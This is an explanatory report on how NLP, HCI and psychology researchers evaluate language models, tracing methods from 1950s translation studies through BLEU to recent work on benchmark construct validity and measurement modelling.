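# Collaboration between NLP, human-computer interaction and psychology researchers on evaluating language models

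## What do NLP, human-computer interaction and psychology each mean by evaluation?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then produces text in response to what a person types. Most people who use language models do so through chatbots. Evaluating a language model means collecting evidence about what it can do, how well it does it, and how it affects the people who use it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests computer systems that handle human language, do much of this work. They also use methods from human-computer interaction (HCI) and psychology, and sometimes work with researchers in those fields. HCI is the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them. Psychology contributes psychometrics, the branch that builds tests of abilities and traits and models their results.

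The three fields use "evaluation" to mean different things. NLP researchers usually score a large number of outputs on a shared set of tasks. HCI researchers study people using a system. Psychologists build an instrument, such as a questionnaire, to measure a quality that nobody can observe directly, and much of their evaluation is of the instrument itself. To see the differences, suppose a university has bought a chatbot for its students and wants to know whether it is helpful.

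### Turning "helpful" into something to measure

Helpfulness is a construct, an abstract quality that researchers want a test to measure. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025), a guide to building questionnaires, stresses that a construct is an indirect attempt to get at real phenomena, not a real thing itself. Researchers therefore have to turn it into concrete tasks and a score, a step called operationalisation. *How to do human evaluation* (Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a team that believes its new translation system is "better" than the old one. The team might define "better" as higher ratings from readers for intelligibility and fidelity, but it could also choose a different definition.

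Researchers define helpfulness in many ways. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) collects definitions from several lines of work. In one, a response is helpful if it fulfils the request and supplies the information needed. In research on robots, one definition is the amount of human effort the robot saves. In peer assessment, helpful feedback contains praise, suggestions and examples. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that a correct answer can still be unhelpful if it is incomplete or long-winded, or if it misreads what the user wanted.

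The same reply can score well or badly for helpfulness depending on how the scale defines it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has a scale from 0 to 3 for helpfulness in the narrow sense of getting the requester's job done. It expressly excludes safety, legality and wisdom, so a refusal scores badly even when refusing was right. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) has a scale from 1 to 5 for replies to people in distress, with the top grade for a reply that combines emotional validation with specific, realistic steps. A panicking student might ask a university's chatbot to forge a doctor's note. If the chatbot declines, acknowledges the panic and explains how to apply for an extension, its reply would earn a 0 or close to it on the first scale but could earn a 5 on the second. Neither score would be a mistake, because the two scales measure different constructs under the same name.

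### NLP: many outputs, one score

NLP's standard tool for comparing models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies*, a set of course slides by Xiao, Blodgett and colleagues, divides a benchmark into three parts: the test items, a method for assessing the model's behaviour on each item, and a method for combining the assessments into an overall result. The formula used to calculate a numerical result is called a metric. When every item has a correct label, common metrics are precision (P, the share of the model's predictions that are correct), recall (R, the share of the true cases that the model found) and the F1 score, which combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

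Free text rarely has one right answer, so metrics such as BLEU, common in machine translation, count the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. Schuff and colleagues illustrate the limits of this with the reference "The boy walked his dog yesterday". The candidate translations "the boy walked his pet yesterday" and "the boy ate his dog yesterday" each share five of their six words and three of their five word pairs with the reference, so BLEU-2, which counts single words and pairs, gives both the same score, about 0.71.

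Human evaluation avoids this problem. Researchers ask people, called raters, to score or label each output or to choose the better of two. Human rating takes money and time, so some teams give the same job to another language model, with a written prompt that sets out the criteria. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the job-done scale above comes from such a prompt. According to Xiao and colleagues, NLP researchers mostly check an automatic metric by how well it correlates with human judgments, and check the human judgments by how much the raters agree.

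For the university, an NLP team might collect a thousand student questions, run several chatbots on all of them, and have raters or a judge model grade every answer. The team would then have several thousand grades and a ranking of the chatbots, and could cheaply repeat the exercise on next month's model. But the team could not tell from the grades whether any student was better off, because the raters would not have the students' problems and nobody would ask the chatbots a follow-up question.

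### HCI: people at work with a system

Writing as HCI researchers, Heuer and Buschek (2021) contrast the two fields in *Methods for the Design and Evaluation of HCI+NLP Systems* by how each involves people. HCI involves a small number directly and deeply, while NLP involves a larger number indirectly, as providers of training data or judges of output. They mention an unpublished fake-news detector that analyzed the style of a text. It reached F1 scores of 80 and higher (out of 100), which is respectable by NLP standards, but in pilot studies its style-based explanations meant little to users. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how both fields can examine the same program properly and form opposite impressions of it.

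HCI has no single standard procedure for evaluation. Xiao and colleagues classify its methods as quantitative or qualitative, and as empirical or analytical. Empirical methods, such as interviews or laboratory studies that measure completion time and errors, need users. Analytical methods don't require recruiting users. An expert may walk through the interface looking for places where people would get stuck, or a researcher may simulate users with a cognitive model. A "user study" is an empirical study that observes or measures people while they use a system.

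Schuff and colleagues describe a study design that would suit the university almost unchanged. In their example, a team has built a chatbot for booking holidays and wants to compare it with an older one. Each participant uses only one of the two, because the sessions are long and people get tired. The team puts equal numbers of native and non-native speakers in each group, so that the effects of language skill are not mistaken for a difference between the chatbots. They count how often participants reach their assigned goals, then give everyone a four-item usability questionnaire.

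*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) shows the kind of data such work produces. Participants completed 20 scenes of a time-critical task with one of two assistants, rating its help as they went. They found one assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the other in 83.8%, and the gap widened during the session because ratings of the weaker assistant fell. In the exit questionnaire, the two groups differed on only one of ten items. How helpful the assistants seemed therefore depended partly on when and how the researchers asked.

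An HCI team at the university would collect completion rates, times, questionnaire scores and interview transcripts, perhaps from a few dozen students. The team would learn a good deal about where and why those students got stuck, but much less about other students or the next version of the chatbot. It would also be difficult to compare the results with those of a laboratory that had asked different questions. To make such comparisons easier, Heuer and Buschek suggest borrowing from NLP by using shared tasks and a fixed set of questions for participants. The team would also need to distinguish whether students were satisfied from whether they benefited. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) want tests of helpfulness to examine how users' state, knowledge and performance relate to their exposure to the system. For the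 university, that would mean checking what students had learned.

### Psychology: building the instrument first

A psychologist would begin with the construct. The guide by Stefana and colleagues has 18 steps, ten of which come before any large survey. A questionnaire's developers define the construct and check whether a suitable instrument already exists. If none does, they write three or four times as many questions as they expect to keep. Three to ten experts review the questions, and the developers interview five to fifteen people from the target population to find out how they understand the questions. The developers then survey a large sample and run a factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. They drop weak questions and test the rest.

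Researchers can often use an existing questionnaire. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) developed a six-item scale of perceived usefulness in two studies with 152 users and four application programs. *Artificial intelligence readiness and its influencing factors among newly qualified nurses* applies the same six items to AI. Nurses rate their agreement with statements such as "Using AI will enhance my work efficiency" on a five-point scale.

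In *Development and psychometric validation of the AI chatbots acceptance and perception scale*, Ibrahim and Nemt-allah (2026) built a scale for almost exactly the university's situation. They started with 25 questions, removed three after nine experts reviewed them, and tried out the rest on 48 students. Answers from 374 students suggested four groups of questions (ease of use, perceived usefulness, trust and accessibility), and answers from a separate sample of 599 fitted that structure better than a single overall factor.

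The university could give its students such a questionnaire and get a usefulness score with some evidence behind it. However, the score would measure only what the students believe. A student can sincerely find a chatbot useful while it teaches them incorrect chemistry, and the questionnaire would not reveal the errors.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Researchers can repeat a test after some weeks (test-retest reliability), compare raters with one another, or check whether the questions on a scale hang together (internal consistency). The usual figure for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. Its standardised form is

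α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of questions and r their average correlation with each other. Six questions with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.86; twelve such questions give 0.92, although they agree with one another no better than the six did. Stefana and colleagues count 0.70 as adequate and 0.90 as excellent, and they warn that selecting questions to raise alpha narrows what the scale covers.

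User studies differ a lot in how many questions they use to measure helpfulness. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) measures "helpfulness and effectiveness" with several questions and reports an alpha of 0.906 for their internal consistency. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents and chatbots, uses one item running from "not helpful" to "helpful", so internal consistency can't be calculated. A single item may still work well enough, but readers have less evidence to judge whether it does.

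Construct validity is how far a score supports claims about the construct it is supposed to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge model that always prefers the longer answer is consistent, but it measures length. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains why researchers should distinguish between reliability and validity when a measure performs badly. If the measure is unreliable, the idea of the construct may be sound and only its practical implementation needs repair, but if the measure is invalid, researchers may have to abandon the idea itself.

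No single number establishes validity. *Position* (2025), a paper that treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social science measurement, describes each kind of validity as a different source of evidence. These are the main ones, applied to the university's chatbot:

| Evidence | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole construct | Test questions about exam dates alone leave out help with coursework |
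| Criterion | Whether scores go together with an outside outcome, at the same time (concurrent) or later (predictive) | Students with the higher-scoring chatbot do better in next week's test |
| Convergent | Whether scores correlate with other measures of the same or a related construct | A judge model's grades rise and fall with students' own ratings |
| Discriminant | Whether scores stay independent of things they should not depend on | Grades do not simply follow the length of the answer |
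| Ecological | Whether conclusions from the test setting hold in real use | A chatbot that helped in the laboratory also helps the night before a deadline |

*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which presents a test of what people know about AI, reports several kinds of validity evidence. Test scores correlated at 0.58 with another set of AI-literacy items (convergent evidence) and at 0.42 with a later quiz (predictive evidence). They correlated at only 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy, which the paper counts as discriminant evidence. That is reasonable if knowing about AI and feeling knowledgeable are separate constructs, but someone who considered them one construct would call the same result a failure to converge. Deciding which reading is right requires a theory of the construct in addition to the statistics.

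Authors also use the labels differently. Stefana and colleagues place convergent and discriminant evidence under construct validity, while Xiao and colleagues list both under criterion-related validity. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) uses the heading "ecological validity" for a correlation of 0.42 between its rubric scores and lay raters' judgments of helpfulness. Those raters were reading replies, not seeking advice for themselves, so the result is better described as convergent evidence. Ecological validity as Xiao and colleagues define it would require a setting, a system and human responses close to those of real use.

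### Borrowing, citing and working together

An NLP team that gives its raters Davis's six questions has borrowed a method, which it can do without involving a psychologist. Schuff and colleagues recommend this kind of borrowing. They point NLP researchers to existing questionnaires for trust, usability and cognitive load, and they warn that a team using an unvalidated scale cannot be certain it is measuring what it intended. Citing another field takes less than borrowing a method, since a team can mention construct validity in a paper's introduction without changing how it scores outputs.

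Collaboration here means that people trained in NLP or machine learning design an evaluation together with people trained in HCI, psychology or another social science. Shared design matters because a psychologist who joins at the end to run the statistics has little say in how "helpful" is defined. Readers can find citations in a paper's reference list and borrowed scales or methods in its methods section, but to identify collaboration they need to know who wrote the paper and what each person did. Collaboration doesn't necessarily produce a better evaluation than borrowing, because a mixed team can build a poor scale and a lone NLP researcher can use a good borrowed one well.

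Heuer and Buschek knew of no good examples of joint work that met their strict standard of contributing to both HCI and NLP. They found that HCI papers mostly applied existing language technology without advancing it, while NLP papers on HCI problems commonly lacked user studies. Their short position paper drew on the work they knew, so this is an informed impression rather than a count. They presented it at a workshop that researchers from the two fields had set up to encourage joint work, with proceedings edited by Blodgett, Madaio and colleagues (2021), *Bridging Human–Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing*. At the same workshop, *An IDR Framework of Opportunities and Barriers between HCI and NLP* (Inie and Derczynski, 2021) offered a starting point for research collaborations.

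## How did psychologists and interface researchers shape evaluation before large language models?

Psychologists were evaluating computer-generated language decades before the 2021 workshop. They evaluated machine translation, which US government agencies began to fund in the 1950s. The output ranged from awkward to unreadable, and the agencies needed a way to judge how bad it was.

### Grades and word counts

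Miller and Beebe-Center (1956), in *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, wanted a single scale for human and machine translations. They simulated machine translation by hand, using four summaries from an acoustics journal, two in French and two in German. They wrote each word on a card, listed possible English equivalents on the back, and used the cards to make six versions of each summary. The crudest version used the first equivalent on every card. For the best, an American who had never seen the original rewrote the text with all the equivalents in view. Speakers of the source language, 11 for French and 10 for German, then graded these versions and the journal's own translation from 0 (no better than no translation) to 100 (the best imaginable).

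The judges complained bitterly about the task and disagreed so much that the differences between methods were barely significant. Unedited versions averaged about 25 for both languages, while rewritten ones averaged 68 for French and 43 for German. One type of rewritten French version averaged 85.5, slightly above the journal's 84.8, although its editor had worked from only two equivalents per word. Miller and Beebe-Center suspected that the judges were rewarding good English, so they asked a second group to grade the translations without seeing the originals. These grades correlated closely with the first group's, which indicated that the first group had largely been grading the quality of the prose.

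They instead wrote a reference translation in advance and calculated the share of its words that also appeared in the translation being tested. For "La maison se trouve à droite", the reference was "The house is on the right" and the test translation was "The house leans to the right". Four of the reference's six words ("the" twice, "house" and "right") appear in the test translation, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. People who knew more German scored higher on average. Three people with little German averaged 0.31, and four with fairly good German averaged 0.65.

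Since any single reference is an arbitrary choice, Miller and Beebe-Center also combined the words of six references. This raised the ceiling from about 0.86 to 0.95 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.58, but did not significantly change the ranking of the translations. Counting pairs of successive words gave lower scores that rose in line with the single-word scores. With three-word sequences, the scores were so low that they no longer seemed to separate good translations from bad.

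They expected word counts to work less well for machines, because a machine can produce most of the right words in an unintelligible order, while a student who knows the vocabulary has usually learned the grammar too. They therefore called matching vocabulary "necessary but not sufficient". In their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace the intuition behind modern overlap metrics to this paper.

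Miller and Beebe-Center also suggested asking readers questions about a translation, since people translate to communicate, but they did not run such a test. Pfafflin ran one at Bell Telephone Laboratories and reported it in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments* (1965). Sixty-four technical staff read Russian engineering passages, half in human and half in machine translation, and answered multiple-choice questions from memory. They averaged 32.7 correct answers for the human translations and 28.4 for the machine ones. People who had read no translation averaged 14.6. For another group that could look back at the text, the averages were closer, at 34.1 and 32.2, and the difference was no longer significant.

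By that measure of comprehension, the machine was nearly as good as a human translator. However, the first group had needed 4.6 minutes per machine-translated passage, compared with 3.7 for a human-translated one. Only a tenth of those who gave an opinion called the machine translations adequate in themselves, though most thought them good enough for deciding whether to order a better translation.

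Pfafflin also asked people to sort single sentences into clear, unclear and meaningless, and the results were much more consistent than the 0 to 100 grades. She attributed this partly to asking only about clarity instead of overall quality. The judgments still depended on what else people were reading. Readers called 91% of human-translated sentences clear when machine translations were mixed in, but 77% when they saw only human translations. Pfafflin found no relation between a machine-translated sentence's clarity and the number of words it shared with the human translation, which was early evidence against using word overlap to judge individual sentences.

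### Carroll's experiment for the ALPAC report

In 1964 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began reviewing machine translation for the US agencies that paid for it. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) lists the committee's members: linguists, an artificial intelligence researcher, two former machine translation researchers, a chairman from Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the psychologist John B. Carroll, who later became known for a theory of human abilities. The committee found no reliable way to measure translation quality, so it paid for Carroll to develop one.

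In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) argued that evaluation had to rest on human judgment. If an objective measure, such as a form of word counting, could be applied directly to a translation, developers could presumably also use it to produce translations, and evaluating those translations with it could become circular. Carroll accepted measurements of readers' behaviour as supporting evidence, but not as a replacement for their judgments.

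He chose two constructs, intelligibility and fidelity, based on the committee's discussions. To build the intelligibility scale, he used what psychologists call the method of equal-appearing intervals, sorting about 200 translated sentences into nine piles so that the steps between neighbouring piles seemed equal. He then wrote a description for each pile. A sentence rated 9 reads like ordinary text, the general idea of one rated 5 is clear "only after considerable study", and one rated 1 is hopelessly unintelligible.

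He measured fidelity indirectly, by having raters read the translation first, then the original, and rate how much the original added. This "informativeness" scale also had nine points, plus a zero for cases where the translator had supplied something that the original left out. A high rating indicated a poor translation, because the reader had missed or misunderstood a lot.

Carroll tested three human and three machine translations of material from a Russian book on cybernetics. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. Eighteen of the raters were Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian, who compared each sentence with a careful English version prepared by two Slavic scholars. The other 18 read Russian well and compared each sentence with the original. Every rater judged all 144 sentences but saw each in only one of the six translations,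 and three raters from each group judged every version of a sentence. The raters practised for an hour beforehand and timed themselves with a stopwatch.

In the shorter account printed with the ALPAC report, Carroll gives the students' average intelligibility ratings. The human translations scored 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Every human translation was significantly better than every machine translation. The method also distinguished the weakest translation in each group of three, but not a supposedly careful published translation (8.30) from one that a translator had dictated quickly (8.21). Machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate as human-translated ones.

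Averaged over a whole translation, intelligibility, informativeness and reading time were almost perfectly correlated. Carroll concluded that intelligibility ratings alone would usually be enough, but he recommended collecting informativeness ratings too, in case a translation was readable but unfaithful. For example, one original sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. Students rated the published human translation, "each machine is far from being called an automaton", 8.33 for intelligibility, but the correct version then scored 5.67 for informativeness, which measured how much it added to the translation. A machine's clumsier "by far not every machine is called automatic machine" scored 7.00 for intelligibility, and the correct version scored only 2.00 for informativeness because the machine had conveyed the meaning better.

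Carroll also estimated how much of the variation in the ratings came from each source. These are his figures for intelligibility, rounded:

| Source of variance | Raters without Russian | Raters with Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between translations | 2.27 | 2.06 |
| Differences between passages | 0 | 0.00 |
| Differences between sentences | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Translations doing better on some passages than on others | 0.08 | 0.04 |
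| Translations doing better on some sentences than on others | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Error (raters disagreeing about the same sentence) | 1.41 | 1.75 |

The top row shows what an evaluator wants to detect, and the other rows show variance that makes it harder to detect. Averaging several raters' scores divides the error variance by the number of raters, so three raters would reduce the students' error variance from 1.41 to 0.47. Informativeness was harder to judge, with an error variance of 3.08 for the same group, so reaching 0.47 would take six or seven raters. Extra raters don't reduce the variance between sentences, which shrinks only when the evaluator uses more sentences. An NLP team planning a human evaluation today also has to choose between spending its money on more raters or more sentences, and few have had such a clear table to plan with.

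The students agreed with one another more than the Russian readers did. This doesn't prove that people who don't know Russian are better raters, because Carroll had selected the students, but not the Russian readers, for verbal ability and scientific interests. He had also told the Russian readers to use their knowledge of the language to work out what a translation meant.

ALPAC relied heavily on the experiment. According to Hutchins, the committee counted the doubled reading time as a cost and calculated that human translation was cheaper than unedited machine output for any document with more than 20 readers. The report ended large-scale US funding of machine translation for many years, though Hutchins points out that some projects had stopped before it appeared and others continued. He also faults the committee for considering only the needs of US scientists and agencies. Carroll's ratings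 could show that the translations were hard to read, but they couldn't determine whether the research should still be funded.

ALPAC nearly meets this report's definition of collaboration. Carroll took his two constructs from discussions in a mixed committee, but he designed the scales and the experiment himself, and no committee member was still building translation systems.

### Cheaper ratings and a model of the user

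When the US defence research agency DARPA resumed funding machine translation in the early 1990s, its evaluators began with methods close to those of the 1950s and 1960s. In *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, White, O'Connell and Carlson describe a 1992 round that used a multiple-choice comprehension test and panels of professional translators who marked errors. These methods worked but were laborious and needed specialists, so in a pre-test for 1993 the evaluators asked nine people with no special language skills to rate the same output. The raters judged adequacy, meaning how much of the content of a human translation was present in each fragment, and fluency, meaning whether each sentence was well formed.

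These ratings closely resemble Carroll's fidelity and intelligibility. They were also faster than the professional panels, taking 11 minutes per passage for adequacy and four for fluency, compared with 26 for the panels. White and colleagues used an F-ratio, the variance between systems divided by the variance within them, to compare how well the methods separated systems. The panels scored 2.15, while five-point scales scored 4.14 for adequacy and 3.30 for fluency. A three-point scale scored only 1.33 for adequacy, worse than the panels, but did slightly better than the five-point scale for fluency. Ratings of the same system still varied a lot, and White and colleagues planned further tests, including a new comprehension test.

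Spoken dialogue systems were harder to evaluate because two systems can do the same job through very different conversations. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues calibrated other measures against usability, a central concern of HCI. They imagined two telephone services for train times. One checks every detail with the caller and usually gets the journey right, while the other checks less, finishes sooner and makes more mistakes. Neither the success rate nor the length of the call shows which service is better, because that depends on how much callers care about accuracy and speed.

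PARADISE estimates this from the callers' own ratings. Evaluators record whether each conversation conveyed the right information and summarise success as kappa (κ), which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the observed share of matches and P(E) the share expected by chance. They also count costs, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings, and ask callers how satisfied they were. Linear regression then finds the weights with which success and costs best predict satisfaction. Walker and colleagues worked through an invented example with 16 users and obtained

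performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs),

where N puts each measure on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The formula accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. It favoured the less accurate service, because these imaginary callers disliked repairs more than they valued success, though the difference between the services was not statistically significant.

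Because the data were made up, the 92% is not evidence that the method works on real callers. PARADISE's lasting contribution was to derive the weights from users instead of leaving them to the developer. Walker and colleagues also pointed out that once evaluators know the weights, they no longer need to collect satisfaction ratings. They urged caution about applying one formula to other systems or tasks. Callers booking a holiday, for example, may not have the same priorities as callers catching a train.

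### BLEU and the return of word counting

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM removed people from routine evaluation. Developers there changed their translation systems daily, but human evaluations could take weeks or months, so the researchers wanted an "automated understudy" for human judges.

Like the 1956 score, BLEU rewards overlap with one or more references, but it divides by the length of the translation under test, not that of the reference. On its own, this would be easy to cheat. A translation consisting of "the" seven times would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", so BLEU gives credit for a word only as often as it occurs in a reference, which leaves 2/7. A translation could also consist of two safe words, so BLEU applies a penalty for brevity. The full formula is

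BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ),

where pₙ is the share of matching sequences of n words, usually for n from 1 to 4, and the weights wₙ are equal. BP is 1 if the translation is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, with r the length of the reference and c that of the translation.

This gives the leaning house example 4/6 for single words, 2/5 for pairs and zero for sequences of three or four, so the whole score is zero. Miller and Beebe-Center had the same problem with triples. Papineni and colleagues avoided it by pooling the counts over hundreds of sentences, so that rare matches add up. They presented BLEU as a measure for whole test sets and warned that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgments.

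IBM's researchers cited neither the 1956 paper nor Carroll, and described BLEU as an adaptation of the word error rate used in speech recognition. Jurafsky and Martin are right that the intuition is the same, but nothing in the BLEU paper suggests that IBM borrowed it from psychologists. The paper does cite work on the DARPA evaluations.

To check BLEU, Papineni and colleagues had ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rate 250 translations of Chinese sentences. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers'. Each correlation used only five data points, one for each of three machine systems and two human translators. Scores of 0 for every machine and 1 for every human would correlate at 0.95 with BLEU's values. More impressively, BLEU ranked the three machines in the same order as the judges did, including two that were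 close together.

BLEU made evaluation much faster. Carroll's 36 raters had spent roughly 200 hours on six translations, including practice, and a developer who wanted to test a seventh would have had to bring people back. With BLEU, developers could reuse the reference translations with almost no extra work. BLEU also made it easier to compare results between laboratories. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports a shared task in which 14 teams from 11 institutions translated between six pairs of languages. The organisers scored the output with BLEU but still collected manual ratings of fluency and adequacy.

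However, BLEU scores are comparable only when they are computed under the same conditions. In Papineni and colleagues' test, a human translator scored 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two. Jurafsky and Martin add that the score depends on how a program splits text into words. They say overlap metrics are best for testing changes to a single system and do poorly at comparing very different kinds of system.

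A BLEU score also carries much less information about readers than the older measures did. A score of 0.26 doesn't correspond to a description of a reader's experience, as a 5 on Carroll's scale does. BLEU combines intelligibility and fidelity into one number, and it doesn't measure how long people took to read the text or whether they could answer questions about it. These losses would have mattered less if researchers had kept BLEU as a stand-in for human judges and regularly checked it against human evaluations.

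### Tuning on the measure

Developers soon did what Carroll had warned about, using a method from Och's *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003) to tune translation systems directly on metrics such as BLEU. Systems of the time ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008) explains that the training procedure works out how the metric's result changes as each weight changes, then picks the weights that give the best result. A higher BLEU score after this training shows that the tuning worked. The translations may well be better too, but the score is weaker evidence of that than it would be if the system had not been tuned on BLEU.

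In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, themselves machine translation researchers, argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that their field relied too much on BLEU. They wrote that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and they gave two significant counterexamples to its correlation with human judgment. This was harsher than the 1956 verdict, which had accepted that matching words were necessary. They also worried that researchers were abandoning promising ideas because the ideas did not raise BLEU.

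Newer metrics such as COMET learn to predict human ratings, so they can recognise a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. Carroll's objection still applies, because developers can optimise a predicted rating as easily as a count of matching words. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem "metric interference". They found that using metrics to filter training data or to choose among candidate translations strongly distorted the scores of individual translations. The distortion also affected metrics that nobody had optimised directly, which casts doubt on the common precaution of tuning on one metric and evaluating with a related one.

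Some researchers now take stronger precautions. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), one fixed metric selects the best of several candidate translations, and five others score the result. People also rated the English-to-Japanese translations. If Pombal and colleagues are right, the five extra metrics offer less protection than five independent ones would, since some may miss the same errors as the selecting metric. The human ratings are a better check, but they cover only one of the seven language pairs.

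## Why did NLP researchers turn to social science measurement?

The arguments over BLEU were mostly about how to score translations. Researchers broadly agreed on what a good translation was, and Carroll could ask his raters whether a sentence was intelligible and faithful. With large language models, researchers began to disagree about what they were trying to measure.

Benchmarks had let researchers postpone that question. In the 1960s, researchers promised DARPA quick solutions to problems such as translation and object recognition, and the agency later struggled to tell whether they had made any progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the agency moved in the late 1980s to concrete problems with public training data and scored models on data not used to train them. In MNIST, a typical benchmark of this kind, a model has to identify the handwritten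 digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87% right. Researchers didn't need a theory of vision to compete on MNIST, because people rarely disagree about which digit an image shows.

Language models weakened this arrangement. They produce open-ended text, which rarely has one correct label, and they quickly solved the benchmarks that did have labels. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, models passed the score of non-expert humans within a year, according to *PhysicsBench* (2026), and researchers released a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Benchmark builders increasingly turned to broad abilities and qualities such as reasoning and safety, terms that, like helpfulness, mean different things to different people.

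NLP researchers had raised this kind of problem before. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 that criticised evaluation methods, and asked how far recent critics were repeating earlier work. Of the 192 papers from NLP's main archive, 46.9% were about metrics and 25.0% were about test data, the category that includes construct validity. The review was not exhaustive, so these shares are rough, but they suggest the field had argued more about scoring than about what its test items measured.

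### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark papers dealt with construct validity. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and NLP conferences and kept 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522, and people chose the final 445.

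Twenty-nine experts in NLP and machine learning reviewed the papers with a shared coding scheme. For each benchmark, they recorded the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims its developers made. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

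Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which has the same form as the kappa in PARADISE but assumes that chance agreement is 1/k for a question with k options. This means the reviewers gave the same answer for about 76% of the papers on a yes/no question, or about 64% on a question with four options. That is moderate agreement, so small differences between the percentages below don't mean much.

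Most papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. Together with the papers that gave no definition, this left about 59% of the benchmarks without an agreed definition. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, though the standard was fairly low, since an argument that the tasks resembled real programming could count. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers had little help judging whether a narrow lead was due to chance.

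Developers also often chose test questions for convenience. In 12.3% of cases, they took them only from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because people take it without a calculator, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on AIME is poor evidence of how it would handle awkward numbers.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review and concludes that the systematic lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review can't support a conclusion that strong, because the reviewers assessed what papers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its developers never showed that it was. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault either, because some qualities, such as harmlessness, have no agreed definition. Bean and colleagues advise developers to state which definition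 they chose and what it leaves out. Still, when developers report no evidence, someone choosing a benchmark can't easily tell which ones are sound.

The reviewers, whose expertise was in NLP and machine learning, took their criteria largely from psychology and applied them without psychologists' help. Psychologists might have been stricter about what counted as evidence.

### Measurement models and stereotypes

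Some of the borrowing began in research on algorithmic fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019, published in conference proceedings in 2021), Jacobs and Wallach argued that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and the way they measure it as the same thing. They proposed measurement modelling, a standard practice in the quantitative social sciences, in which researchers write down how they think an unobservable construct relates to what they can observe.

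Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, which is easy to measure. If h is a person's true height, each reading is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error in reading n. If the errors scatter around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. Carroll relied on similar reasoning when he averaged his raters' scores. But if the heights come from dating websites, averaging doesn't remove the error. Both men and women overstate their height there, and men do so more often and by more. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

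The assumptions matter more when a score is used to decide what happens to someone. The UK's Universal Credit system, which pays benefits according to income, totalled a claimant's wages over a one-month window. A person paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The addition was correct, but the system wrongly assumed that each one-month window would contain only one month's pay. COMPAS, which US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, has a similar weakness. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But police don't catch every offender and sometimes arrest innocent people, so COMPAS could predict arrests perfectly and still misjudge who reoffends.

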